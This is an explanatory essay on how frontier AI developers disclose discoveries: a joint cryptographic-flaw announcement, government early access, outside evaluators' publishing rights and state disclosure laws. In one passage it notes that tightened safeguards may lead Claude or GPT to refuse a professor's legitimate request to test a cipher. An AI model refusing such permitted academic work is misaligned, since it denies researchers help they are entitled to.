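Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026. They explained that the flaws lie in the mathematics rather than in anyone's software, so no single company could have issued a patch. They recommend moving to newer standards that rest on different mathematics. The government had told the public on December 2 to hurry this move, three days before the companies described what they had found.

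The order of disclosure gave defenders a head start, but it also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting official warnings unsettled financial markets that week. People outside the small group that knew the details had to guess how bad the problem was.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably gained only a modest competitive advantage. Both now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and they know which systems to fix first. Other companies have to work from general advice, though the advice to switch is the same for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which rivals might have used to estimate how quickly their unreleased models were improving.

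Academic cryptographers may lose more. The two companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This makes sense as protection against criminals, but Claude or GPT may also refuse to help a professor test a cipher. In July, outsiders could read about Anthropic's attacks and try to improve them, but in December they could do neither. The difference is defensible because the July attacks threatened nothing in use and the December ones might, but it still moves part of a traditionally open science inside two companies and a government.

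A government that learns of a discovery first may also have its own uses for it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool built to exploit it. Criminals used the stolen tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In the December case, the NSA publicly urged people to move to safer encryption, so the government did not simply keep the weakness for spying.

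Giving a government centre early information about discoveries works well only if its officials have some independence. Officials at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, were supposed to work independently within the Commerce Department. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the administration had recently asked them to report informally to a White House office. If politicians can influence what such a centre does with early information, companies the government favours may hear about a discovery before others do.

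In the invented case, telling the government first would leave A's advantage at fourfold. Officials could check the monitor and might ask A to give it to B. Holding back the method for halving training costs in this way is harder to justify, because the method isn't a flaw that anybody needs time to fix. The government might want it for its own laboratories, or might want to keep it from foreign ones. Either reason would favor more secrecy over eventual publication.

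### What evaluators may publish

A company can take a middle course between secrecy and full publication by letting outside evaluators see its models and methods. The evaluators then tell the public whether the models are safe without describing how to build them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside a company could also let rivals learn about new models sooner, which would make it easier for all the companies to hold back.

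In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set out conditions for the arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later.

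The companies were less generous in private negotiations, where both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working in two laboratories at the same time.

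The companies disputed parts of this account, and Stan (2026) summarises their replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when the cuts are large. One of the sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

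The fear about trade secrets is reasonable. In the hypothetical case, an evaluator who explained why A's monitor improved might reveal how A halved its training costs. But another person told Reuters that information a company considers secret can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. A company that edits the report can remove an embarrassing finding along with a valuable method. It would help to have a third party decide disputed cuts to the report, and to let evaluators disclose that large cuts exist, as OpenAI does.

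Barring evaluators from working in two laboratories would protect secrets but somewhat hurt the public, because no evaluator could compare two companies' models with inside access to both. Few people can do this work, so a ban would also leave fewer evaluators for smaller developers if the largest ones hired first.

Formal rights may not be enough either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, an independence standard written by a group of evaluators, can't deal with evaluators who soften a report because they want the company to invite them back. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. A developer could in theory learn a rival's secrets through an evaluator it owned, or use the evaluator to damage the rival. That risk would give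 companies a stronger reason to resist disclosure than any they have now.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Two state laws set a minimum level of disclosure that companies can't negotiate away. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main requirements of both laws apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

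| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan for managing catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

SB 53 also requires a report with each new frontier model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which matters because rivals and the public can't see those models.

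Neither law makes a company publish its training methods, code or weights. Under SB 53, a developer can remove trade secrets, or details that would endanger security, from the documents it publishes. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports go to state officials and are exempt from the state's public records law. In the invented case, A would have to describe how it manages the risks of its model, but it could keep both the cheaper training method and the details of the monitor secret.

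These disclosure laws do little to close the gap between developers. They give the public and officials more information about risk, and they give smaller developers examples of safety plans to copy, but a rival may learn very little about why an incident happened.

A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. But the revenue threshold spares start-ups most of the work, so the relative cost is highest for companies that have just crossed it. The largest developers published safety plans before the laws required them, which makes their extra cost smaller still. Audits could cost more than paperwork. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large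 frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The definition of a frontier model may matter more than the cost. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, which suggests that many leading models could fall below the threshold if Anthropic counts compute the same way. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety plan if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but it might not have to publish a report on each of the others. More efficient training methods will bring more capable models below the threshold. If a new method cut the operations developer A needs to train a model from 1.5 × 10^26 to 0.75 × 10^26, an equally capable model would no longer require a report.
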